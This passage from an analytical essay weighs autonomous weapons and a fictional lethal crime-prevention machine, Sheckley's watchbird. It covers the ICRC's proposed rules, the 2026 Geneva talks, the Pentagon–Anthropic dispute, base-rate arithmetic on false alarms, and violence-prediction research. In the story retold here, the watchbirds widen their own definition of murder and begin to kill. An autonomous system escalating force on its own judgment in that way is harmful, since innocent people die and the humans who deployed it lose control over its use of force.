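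Most of these demands are contingent objections, since a city could meet them with better records, independent inquiries and honest reporting, though it might not. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns that a state could hold all the evidence needed to establish its legal responsibility for an attack and disclose none of it to its public. If a city did this, its residents could not check who was suffering the false alarms.

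The city also has a respectable reason for some secrecy. If it published the exact signs the watchbird looks for, the actor's friends could learn to avoid them, but so could murderers. The city could instead let independent inspectors see the signs and publish only their findings. That would protect the catch rate, but residents would have to take the inspectors' word that the machine was fair to them.

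## The middle position: prohibit some machines and restrict the rest

Most governments and campaigners who want new rules for autonomous weapons would prohibit the kinds they think worst and limit how armies use the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps the people those laws protect, has worked out this view in the most detail.

The ICRC (2021) asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that apply force to people, and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Armies could use the rest only against certain targets, for a limited time, over a limited area and away from civilians, with a supervisor who could switch the weapon off. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) repeats that the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons".

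### The reasons for each line

The prohibition on unpredictable weapons extends an old rule in the laws of war, which forbids weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects it cannot limit. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) compares using a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict to firing blind, citing complex swarms and weapons that keep learning after they are switched on. The ICRC adds that if nobody can explain why a machine struck a particular person, it will be hard to hold anyone to account. These objections are contingent, since a more predictable machine would avoid them. They apply to the watchbird's learning circuits, which Gelsen also opposed, but perhaps not to the basic model with its fixed signs.

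The ICRC has an ethical and a legal argument for prohibiting weapons that target people. The ethical argument is based on dignity, moral responsibility, and a person's freedom to hold fire even when shooting would be lawful. The legal argument is that a machine cannot reliably tell whom the law protects. A soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one raising his rifle to shoot. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy is a lawful target while he does it, but one who steals them for personal gain is not. Governments disagree even about the white flag, which Belgium and France treat as a sign of surrender and Canada and the United States treat as a request to talk.

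The legal argument would weaken if machines became much better at reading a scene, but the ethical one would not. The legal argument also applies only partly to a machine meant to stop murders. Much of it concerns soldiers who have just surrendered or collapsed and so are no longer lawful targets, whereas a watchbird is supposed to respond to what a man is about to do, whatever his status. If Greco had dropped his pistol and surrendered, a watchbird that worked properly would have left him alone. But the actor who points a pistol at a cashier shows that a machine can misread a scene in a city as badly as on a battlefield.

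The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons because a commander who activates one doesn't choose its targets one by one. It wants her to make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which she can do only if few kinds of strike are possible. A weapon triggered by the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to sink a merchant ship, but one that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers are using may well hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC would therefore allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. Unlike a bus that carries troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, these rarely become civilian objects between the launch and the strike.

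### Why an interceptor passes and a watchbird fails

A gun that defends a warship against missiles meets almost all of these conditions. Most importantly, its target is a military object with nobody inside, so nobody dies when the gun works as intended. The gun stays on the ship, fires for a short time, and usually operates far from civilians. A sailor supervises it, though he may have only seconds to intervene.

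Interceptors can still kill people by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Supporters of the middle position would still allow interceptors, because such accidents are rare and missiles would kill many more people if nobody could stop them. The watchbird's defenders make the same argument from lives saved.

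The middle position would prohibit the watchbird, including a version that could only stun, because it applies force to people. Even if governments made an exception for murderers, the watchbird would break most of the restrictions because it patrols a crowded city unsupervised.

A treaty on weapons of war might not cover a police machine in peacetime, but human rights law would. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people might end up being used by police, which would probably break the rule that police use force only as a last resort. This objection is strong against a machine that shoots whoever matches a description, but weaker against one that stuns first and kills only a man who keeps trying to commit murder. If such a machine could judge when nothing milder would work, the ICRC would have to rely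 mainly on its ethical argument, which is least persuasive when the machine kills someone like Greco to save his victim.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. In 2023 they told a group of experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), but left open whether it would be legally binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report on 4 September 2026.

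Governments were much closer to agreeing on the middle position's demand that weapons be predictable than on its ban on targeting people. The draft that the experts were discussing in August would have prohibited weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit, and it required human judgement and control. But the ICRC complained that the draft did not ban targeting people, and that the negotiators had removed an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

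In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, with 163 votes in favour. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), the five states that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Such resolutions don't oblige states to negotiate, and those that voted for talks may still disagree on a text.

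The convention's members then met in Geneva for the review conference they hold every five years. It was scheduled for 16 to 20 November but ended after 4 a.m. on the 21st. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with two other groups, had asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty within one year.

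Ukraine depends heavily on drones and has more reason than most countries to want better ones. Yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the states that supported a binding agreement or would accept one. A government can therefore need such weapons in a war and still accept rules for them.

The convention works by consensus, so one member can block what all the others want. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words. They finally agreed that the experts should "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, it will cover how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the experts are to recommend what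 legal form it should take.

The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, which only required the experts to produce elements of an instrument. But the states have not promised to make the result binding or to prohibit any particular weapon, and any state that objected in November can object again in 2028. In the meantime, states may go on building and using autonomous weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

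Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate in the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, or on their own, as the countries that banned anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. They would probably get stricter rules sooner, but they could not make the United States, Russia or Israel sign the treaty.

### The case for existing law

Opponents of a treaty accept that the law limits how armies may use autonomous weapons. The United States has long argued that the laws of war apply to every weapon, whatever its technology. If a machine cannot tell soldiers from civilians well enough to attack lawfully, using it is already illegal. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat this rule or forbid weapons that armies could use lawfully. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva experts, the American delegation added that autonomy could protect civilians, for example by identifying targets more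 accurately or by making munitions destroy themselves if they miss.

The Pentagon's policy, a 2012 directive revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where to release a weapon, for how long and against what, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in an emergency.

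The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases by shooting at incoming objects. So the Pentagon, like the ICRC, treats interceptors more leniently than machines that might attack people. But it wants those machines to get more scrutiny, while the ICRC wants them banned.

The American argument is persuasive on one point, which is that a treaty can't make a lawful attack less harmful by changing the kind of machine that carries it out. But existing law is very general. It requires commanders to take precautions to spare civilians, without specifying how many hours an autonomous weapon may patrol or how predictable it has to be. Each government sets these limits for itself, usually in secret, and can relax them whenever it likes. A treaty would give other states specific rules to cite when they object.

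### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 raised the question of whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the law. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

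Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He called partly autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said that even fully autonomous ones might be critical for national defence. But he did not think current AI systems were reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and he said his company would not knowingly put soldiers and civilians at risk. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable. Amodei also argued that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist.

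Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said the department would not let a company dictate how the military made operational decisions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic later challenged the designation in court.

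Anthropic's stated reasons for opposing autonomous weapons were poor reliability and a lack of oversight, both of which could change. Amodei did not claim that only a human may decide to kill, and he explicitly left room for fully autonomous weapons in future. The company did object to mass surveillance of Americans on principle, saying in its reply to Hegseth that it would violate fundamental rights. In the same reply, it again objected to autonomous weapons because today's models were not reliable enough.

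Better models would not remove all of Amodei's worries. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he feared that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Human soldiers can refuse an order to fire on their fellow citizens. This objection is about who controls the weapons, so it could remain however accurate they become. It is still contingent, though, because enough outside checks on those in command might answer it.

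In this exchange, the Pentagon said it didn't want fully autonomous weapons, but argued about who had the authority to rule them out. OpenAI published a clause from its rival agreement with the Pentagon that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve every strike, so the clause lets the government set the limit, which Anthropic had refused to allow.

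Anthropic also takes a middle position, but it differs from the ICRC's. Amodei would keep AI out of fully autonomous weapons until it is reliable and properly supervised, whereas the ICRC would never let a machine choose a human target, however reliable it became. Amodei's stated reasons would no longer count against the basic watchbird if it were shown to work and the city supervised it well.

### Is the line in the right place?

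The ICRC's proposal would allow an army to send an autonomous missile to sink a warship with two hundred sailors on board, because a warship is an object that is military by nature, but not to use an autonomous gun to shoot one sentry. This distinction is hard to explain if it is wrong to let a machine decide who dies, because the sailors also die by a machine's choice.

The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, but thinks they are most serious when a person is the direct target. The ethical reason for this distinction is not obvious, because an anti-ship missile reduces sailors to their ship's radar signature, which is no more respectful than reducing a sentry to the shape of his body. The legal argument explains the distinction better, since a warship is easy to recognise and stays a lawful target for longer than a man who may be about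 to surrender. The distinction therefore makes much more sense as a rule for preventing mistakes than as an account of what is wrong with machine killing.

A rule can be useful even if its limits are somewhat arbitrary. The treaty against anti-personnel landmines leaves anti-tank mines legal, although they also kill people. Governments could agree on that distinction because officers could understand it and most armies could manage without the banned weapons. The ICRC hopes for a similar distinction for autonomous weapons, which it says armies already use almost entirely against objects.

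But landmines are easier to check for. An inspector can dig one up, whereas two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person to press a button. The ICRC observes that many remotely controlled weapons can already find and track targets, and that a software update or a change of doctrine could let them fire by themselves. After a strike, the wreckage might not show which kind of drone it was. Armies could keep tamper-proof records of each human approval, but a government that had broken the rules would be unlikely to share those records, and one that had followed the rules might not want to reveal how its weapons work.

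A ban would still have some value without inspections, because soldiers talk, companies advertise, and a government that has to hide a weapon can't easily train its whole army to use it. The ICRC considers the ban on blinding lasers a success and points out that governments adopted it before armies had begun to use the lasers widely. Still, an army losing a war would be strongly tempted to break a ban if it could gain an advantage cheaply and secretly. The landmine ban has weakened as several European countries have withdrawn because of the threat from Russia, ThePrint reported.

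The most serious objection is that a prohibited machine could have saved civilians. Heyns gives the example of a weapon that could enter a building and attack only the enemy commander. The ICRC's rule forbids this weapon because it targets a person, but doesn't stop a pilot from bombing the building. The laws of war might allow the bombing even though it would also kill the civilians inside.

The ICRC denies that autonomous weapons are more precise. It argues that their users know less about what the weapons will hit, and when, than people who choose each target themselves, which makes it harder to comply with the law. It also says that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians.

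Neither point settles the matter. The person who launches an autonomous weapon knows less about its eventual target, but the weapon's cameras may record more than she could see, because they are in the room at the moment of the strike. Whether this leads to fewer mistakes is a factual question, and the answer may vary by weapon. The recent wars are poor evidence either way, since people selected most of the targets.

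The ICRC replies more convincingly that a weapon built for careful use will not be limited to it. Armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify it, and a government that bought it to spare civilians in one building could use it against a crowd. An exception for a single known target in a closed space might save some lives, but it would also give every army a reason to develop a machine that can recognise and kill a person.

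## Does stopping seventy per cent of murders save lives on balance?

A catch rate of seventy per cent shows how many victims a machine saves, provided we know how many murders people attempt. It shows nothing about how many harmless people the machine kills. A formula that includes them is:

net lives saved = sM(1 − wd) − Nfd

M is the number of murder attempts in a year and s is the catch rate, so the machine saves sM victims. N is the number of harmless encounters it examines and f is the false alarm rate, so it wrongly attacks Nf people. d is the chance that an intervention kills its target, and w is how much an attacker's life counts, from 0 (his death is no loss) to 1 (his death is as bad as anyone else's).

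Nobody can measure w, because it is a moral judgement. Someone who thinks Greco made himself liable to be killed may set it close to 0, while a consequentialist who counts all lives equally will set it at 1. If w is 1 and every intervention kills, even a machine that made no mistakes would save no lives on balance, since it would kill one person for each person it saved. Most people think the rival in the earlier example may throw his grenade at the jealous man, so they shouldn't set w at 1 when they judge the machine.

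### A worked example

Suppose a country has 10,000 murder attempts a year and its machine has a catch rate of 70 per cent, so it stops 7,000 murders. The machine also examines 100 million harmless encounters a year. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it leaves harmless people alone 99.99 per cent of the time but still attacks 10,000 of them. Only 7,000 of its 17,000 interventions, or 41 per cent, are therefore correct.

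The result then depends mostly on how often an intervention kills.

| Chance that an intervention kills | Victims saved | Harmless people killed | Attackers killed | Net lives if w = 0 | Net lives if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 7,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | −3,000 | −10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 6,000 | 5,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,000 | 10 | 7 | 6,990 | 6,983 |

If every intervention is fatal, the machine kills more innocent people than it saves, even if the attackers' lives count for nothing. To break even, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 14,300. At that rate it would kill 7,000 harmless people to save 7,000 victims, which few people would call a success. In the formula, killing a harmless person is no worse than failing to save a victim, but most people who believe in rights would demand a much better ratio.

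If only 1 intervention in 1,000 kills, the machine still knocks down 10,000 harmless people a year, but only about 10 of them die and it saves nearly 7,000 lives on balance. The choice of w then hardly affects the result, so people who disagree about the value of a murderer's life could agree about this machine.

These results assume that each attempt would have killed exactly one person if the machine had not stopped it, but many attempted murders fail without any machine, and some killers have several victims. If half the attempts would have failed anyway, the machine saves 3,500 people instead of 7,000, and the break-even rate becomes about 1 in 28,600. The formula also assumes that the machine never hits a bystander, that nobody else would have stopped the same attempts, and that an attacker who survives does not try again. The last assumption favours the machine, because at the lowest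 death rate in the table 6,993 attackers survive and could try again unless someone arrests them.

The value of d depends on whom the weapon hits as well as on the weapon itself. In Sheckley's story, a watchbird gives a mild shock to an old man who is stalking a fly with a rolled newspaper, and his weak heart stops. If false alarms fall mainly on frail people, the machine will kill a larger share of the harmless people it hits than of the murderers it hits.

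### Rare murders and common encounters

The machine is wrong so often because there are about 10,000 harmless encounters for every murder attempt. A hundred million encounters a year is few for a machine that patrols a whole country, since in a population of 300 million it means looking at each resident once every three years. If the machine looked at everyone once a day, that would be about 110 billion encounters a year. It would then need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 16 million to break even when every intervention kills.

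One remedy is to have the machine examine fewer encounters, such as only those in which somebody is already pointing a weapon. That would exclude nearly all the people walking their dogs. But the remaining encounters would look much more like murder, since they would include the actor with his pistol and the cashier behind the counter. The false alarm rate would probably rise, though the number of false alarms could still fall considerably.

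Raising the catch rate can make things worse by adding false alarms. Greco was leaning against a building with his hands in his pockets and showed none of the usual signs of a murderer. A standard loose enough to include him may also include many innocent people doing the same. Suppose the engineers adjust the machine in the invented country so that it catches all 10,000 attempts, and again that every intervention kills. The change saves 3,000 more victims. Even on a simple count of innocent lives, it is worth making only if it adds fewer than 3,000 false alarms, so the false alarm rate can't rise beyond 1.3 in 10,000.

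### How well can anyone predict violence?

Psychiatrists, prisons and police forces have used structured tools to predict violence for decades. Most are checklists or statistical models that draw on details such as a person's criminal record, drug use and mental health. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for 24,847 people from 13 countries, most of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. The tools designed to predict violence had given a rating of moderate or high risk to 92 per cent of the people who later committed it, and to 64 per cent of those who did not. In the typical sample, 41 per cent of the people rated as a moderate or high risk went on to be violent.

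By coincidence, 41 per cent is also the share of correct interventions in the worked example. The tools matched it despite a far higher false alarm rate because violence was far more common among the people they were used to assess. In the typical sample, 32 per cent went on to commit violence, so picking names at random would have been right about a third of the time. If a tool with the same error rates were applied to the encounters in the invented country, it would flag 9,200 murderers and 64 million harmless people, so only about one alarm in 7,000 would be correct.

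Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools could roughly sort groups of people by risk but could not reliably predict what an individual would do. They thought the tools were better at identifying people who were unlikely to be violent, and that they should not be the sole basis for detaining anyone. Killing someone on the same basis would be much harder to defend.

Later research has not found a large improvement. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients leaving secure hospitals. They compared tools by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who becomes violent than to one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. For violent reoffending, the four tools with enough good studies to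 combine scored between 0.64 and 0.72. Ogonah and colleagues also judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, and only nine reported how many people the tools had wrongly flagged or missed. Police tools for domestic violence do about as well. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2023) put most of those tested in Australia between 0.60 and 0.75.

An AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it can make a tool look more useful than it is. A tool may usually rank a killer above a harmless person and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

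This happened when Spivak and McEwan (2025) tried to predict killings within families. Their paper, *Why accurate assessment of family violence homicide risk is not possible*, covers all 38,454 reports of family violence that police in the Australian state of Victoria recorded over seven months, with a one-year follow-up of the people involved. The researchers found 55 cases of lethal or nearly lethal violence, about 1 in 700 reports. Their statistical model combined twelve well-known warning signs and had an AUC of 0.67, similar to the other tools.

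With a cut-off low enough to catch 85 per cent of the violent cases, the model was wrong about 99.8 per cent of the people it flagged, or all but one in 500. That catch rate is higher than the watchbird's 70 per cent. A stricter cut-off caught only 25 per cent of the cases, and the model was still wrong about 99.7 per cent of the people it flagged. One of the warning signs, an assault on a pregnant woman, roughly tripled the odds of lethal or nearly lethal violence, but the risk was still very small.

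Spivak and McEwan acknowledge that police reports miss a lot of family violence and that officers may not notice every warning sign. Better data might therefore improve the model, though its predictions would have to improve enormously to justify force against anyone it flagged. The researchers recommend predicting serious family violence in general, which is more common than killing, and helping the families at risk. That would probably prevent some killings too.

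### Britain's homicide prediction project

The British government investigated whether much more data would help. In 2021 the prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice to find out whether sharing police data could improve the assessment of people on probation. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* later disclosed documents that called the work the Homicide Prediction Project. Statewatch, a campaign group, objected that the data covered victims and vulnerable people as well as suspects, and that the ministry's earlier tools were less accurate for Black offenders than for white ones. (If a lethal machine had the same fault, its false alarms might fall unfairly as well.)

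The Ministry of Justice said in 2023 that the work was for research only and would not affect any individual's treatment. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings. The researchers started with 274,811 people with criminal convictions and assembled more than 1,500 variables about them, from their prison behaviour to their psychiatric treatment. They then checked who was convicted of serious violence over the next nine years.

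Even in this group, and over such a long period, only 4.2 per cent were convicted of such an offence, or about 11,500 people, against more than 263,000 who were not. Most of the 11,500 may not have been murderers, because the researchers counted any non-sexual offence that caused death or serious harm, apart from offences such as dangerous driving. A longer period and a broader definition make violence easier to study, but they make the results less relevant to a machine that has to decide whether to shoot somebody tonight.

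Setchi and colleagues found that data on prison behaviour and better summaries of criminal history could improve the ministry's predictions. Records from two local police forces added nothing significant, but they covered less than a tenth of the group. The researchers stress that nobody can predict such offences "with any high certainty" and that they can say only that some people are at higher risk than others.

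This counts against a machine that picks out future murderers from their records, but less against the basic watchbird, which responds to signs that appear when somebody is about to kill. Fazel and colleagues warn against comparing tools that predict the future with medical tests that detect a condition the patient already has. A raised pistol is a different kind of evidence from a criminal record, and a machine that waits for it may be far more accurate, though it would have less time to act.

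### Recognising a threat in front of the machine

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The batteries had to identify objects already in the air, not predict anyone's behaviour. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Its automatic identification signal was not working, and the system classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. Ten days later, another battery shot down an American navy jet.

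In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance. It found that the Patriots had engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, certainly succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. But allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of some sixty Patriot units. The task force estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could happen.

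The Patriots may have saved lives on balance, since nobody knows how many people the nine missiles would have killed. Their false alarm rate per encounter was probably below 1 in a million, far lower than the rate in the worked example. However, the skies over a war zone are much simpler than a city. Military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them, and air forces tell their own units which routes are safe, but a man reaching into his coat has no similar way to show that he is harmless.

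Machines that look for weapons in ordinary crowds have done much worse. In 2024, New York's police tested artificial intelligence scanners in the subway. In 2,749 scans, the scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The false alarm rate was over 4 per cent, and fewer than one alarm in ten was for a weapon. A machine with the same false alarm rate would attack more than four million harmless people in the invented country. However, a false alarm in the subway leads only to a bag search, so the makers had little reason to set the scanners as cautiously as they would set a machine that kills.

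False alarms can become dangerous when people act on them. At a school near Baltimore in October 2025, a camera system flagged a teenager's crisp packet as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the head teacher did not know that and called for help. A test of the camera system alone could have revealed the false alarm, but not the human error that followed.

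Neither system tried to recognise murder, which is harder than recognising a gun. Most people who carry a weapon are not about to kill anyone, and a murderer may use an ordinary object such as a cushion. But newer machines will surely improve on these systems, so one scanner's poor result does not set a permanent limit.

An unarmed trial could measure a better machine's false alarm rate. If the machine watched about 43,000 harmless encounters without a false alarm, its makers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below the break-even figure of 1 in 14,300. The trial would have to include people likely to trigger false alarms, such as actors, butchers and children with toy guns. The machine that looks at everyone every day would need about 47 million encounters without a false alarm to pass the same test.

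The catch rate is harder to measure, because murder attempts are rare and a successful intervention removes the evidence. If the machine knocks a man down before he draws his pistol, nobody may know whether he would have fired. Researchers could have an unarmed machine record its verdicts silently, then compare them with the murders that occurred. But if the machine turned out to be good at this, its owners would have done nothing to stop murderers it had identified.

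### How well do people do?

Human predictions of murder are also poor. Thornton (2017), a former English chief constable, compared officers' assessments of domestic violence with what happened afterwards. In 13 murder cases, the police had already been in contact with the victim but had not rated the case as high risk. When near-fatal assaults are included, they had rated only 6 of the cases known to them as high risk, missing 89 per cent. They had also rated 2,721 other cases as high risk in which no deadly violence followed.

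So the officers were right about roughly one high-risk case in 450. The Victorian model did about as well, at one in 500 with its looser cut-off, but it caught 85 per cent of the deadly cases, compared with the officers' 11 per cent. The two studies come from different countries and define their cases differently, so the comparison is rough. Some of the English officers' false alarms may have been successes, if a high-risk rating led them to protect a woman whose partner would otherwise have killed her, but domestic murders are far too rare for this to explain all of them.

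Other research also favours formal methods over unaided judgement. Setchi and colleagues cite studies from more than thirty countries suggesting that structured tools predict violent reoffending better than clinical judgement alone. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, describes a study in which computer predictions based on criminal history beat predictions based on the questionnaire that British police use in domestic abuse cases. The computer learned from the outcomes of tens of thousands of incidents, more than any officer sees in a career. But these included only reported violence, so it may have been partly predicting who would call the police.

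People also make fatal mistakes about what they see. In 1994 two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq flew past a pair of American helicopters to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. In 1999 four New York policemen fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man whose wallet they had mistaken for a gun.

Sheckley's manufacturers compare an ideal machine with real people. They judge the watchbird by test reports and the first week's figures, and people by the murder statistics. A reader of Arkin's argument can make the same mistake by comparing the angry soldiers in the survey with a robot whose sensors always work. The opposite mistake is to compare a scanner that beeps at harmless passengers with a calm, well-trained policeman who would never have shot Diallo. A fair test would give the machine and ordinary officers the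 same scenes, with the same information and time to decide, and would count the mistakes people make when they rely on the machine.

But even a machine that beats the officers on this test can kill more people than they do, because it makes far more decisions. Suppose police officers wrongly shoot in 1 out of every 1,000 harmless encounters in which they consider firing. If there are 100,000 such encounters a year, they kill 100 innocent people. The machine in the worked example makes a tenth as many mistakes per encounter, but it examines 100 million encounters and so attacks 10,000 harmless people. Similarly, the Victorian model seems to have been more accurate than the English officers, but shooting everyone it flagged would have killed many harmless people.

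### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only the murders the machine interrupts and the people it strikes, so it omits several effects of having such a machine overhead.

Some people might never attempt murder if they expected the machine to stop them. If a fifth of the would-be murderers in the invented country gave up, that alone would save 2,000 people. The machine would then stop 70 per cent of the remaining 8,000 attempts, bringing the total saved to 7,600 instead of 7,000. This is an advantage, but we can't assume it is large, because the research on executions established little about deterring murderers.

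The murderers who remain would adapt. They might learn which signs the machine detects and hide them, or use poison, or kill indoors. If the catch rate fell to 50 per cent, the machine would save 5,000 people while still attacking as many harmless people as before, and the break-even false alarm rate would fall to 1 in 20,000. A murderer could also use the machine as a weapon, for example by tricking a rival into making a gesture that it treats as an attack.

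Somebody might also take control of the machine, or its owners might turn it on people they dislike. This may be unlikely in any one year, but it could kill a huge number of people. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone seizes the whole fleet, turns up its power and kills a million people. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the less deadly machine in the table would still save many more lives than it takes. If the chance is 1 in 100, it adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, more than the machine prevents. Nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart, and the test figures for catch rates and false alarms would be the same in both cases.

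Such a machine could reduce fear or increase it. In the early weeks of Sheckley's story, people are no longer afraid to visit parks after dusk, which benefits even those who would never have met a murderer. Later, farmers and fishermen are afraid to work, and food runs short. A false alarm can also kill someone the machine never touches, as when a watchbird drives a surgeon away from the operating table and the patient dies.

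False alarms can also lower the catch rate, since a machine that is busy with one person can't protect another. In the invented country, 59 per cent of interventions are false alarms. By the end of the story, homicide has risen by 50 per cent because the watchbirds are busy guarding cars and attacking spiders.

A government would need to find out which of these effects were happening, and it could not rely on the machine's own records. If officials in the invented country counted every intervention as a murder prevented, they would announce 17,000 prevented murders in a year with only 10,000 attempts. The watchbirds make a similar mistake with deadlier results, because their definition of murder has widened so much that murder seems to be increasing. They conclude that stunning has failed and start to kill.

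The homicide rate is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the machine's own assessments, but it changes for many other reasons. *What's Driving the Homicide Decline?* (Roberts, 2026) describes a meeting at which about four dozen crime scholars assessed nearly fifty possible causes of the fall in American homicide between 2022 and 2026. A government that had deployed watchbirds everywhere in 2022 would probably have claimed credit for that fall. It could learn more by introducing them in some cities before others, choosing the order at random, and comparing all wrongful deaths in the two groups, including those the machines caused.

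## Must a person approve each killing?

People would write the watchbird's rules, test it and switch it on. Its defenders can therefore use Baker and Heller's reply to Asaro, that people do decide to kill, but earlier than a policeman would. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, takes the same view of autonomous weapons and points out that many conventional weapons also lack continuous human oversight.

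Courts met a simpler version of the problem long ago, because landowners used to protect their property with guns that fired by themselves.

### Spring guns

A spring gun is a loaded gun with a wire attached to the trigger, so that an intruder who trips the wire is shot. *Bird v. Holbrook*, an English case of 1828, concerned a man who set one in his walled garden after thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20. He put up no warning, and the gun wounded someone who went in to fetch a stray peafowl. The court found for the wounded man. Judge Burrough reasoned that the owner could not even have detained this trespasser in person, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

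The best-known American case is the Iowa Supreme Court's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for about ten years. They tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who was looking for old bottles and fruit jars to steal, opened the door and was shot, losing much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the court let the award stand.

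In both cases, the rule lets a device use only the force its owner could lawfully have used if he had been there. This partly supports the watchbird's defenders, because it treats the gun's shot as the owner's own act. The trial judge in Iowa also gave the jury an exception that helps them, saying that a spring gun would be justified against someone committing a violent felony or endangering human life. Greco was endangering human life, so the rule does not forbid the shock that killed him, although nobody approved it.

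A spring gun cannot tell who has opened the door. The Supreme Court of Iowa listed earlier cases in which spring guns had killed a boy at a chili stand and a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop. A watchbird is meant to check first, and under the legal rule, whether its force is lawful depends almost entirely on how well it checks. But the rule won't satisfy Asaro, because it settles how much force a device may use and leaves open whether somebody must consider each person before the device uses it.

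### Mines and ship guns

Armies have used a similar device, the antipersonnel mine, on a much larger scale. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 162 countries remain in the treaty that bans these mines after the recent European withdrawals. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians.

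A soldier who lays a mine makes a decision, as the watchbird's engineers do. Most governments have banned mines, so they evidently don't think his decision makes the weapon acceptable. But they object mainly because mines go on killing civilians for years after the fighting has moved elsewhere, so the ban doesn't show that they would reject a device that chose its victims better.

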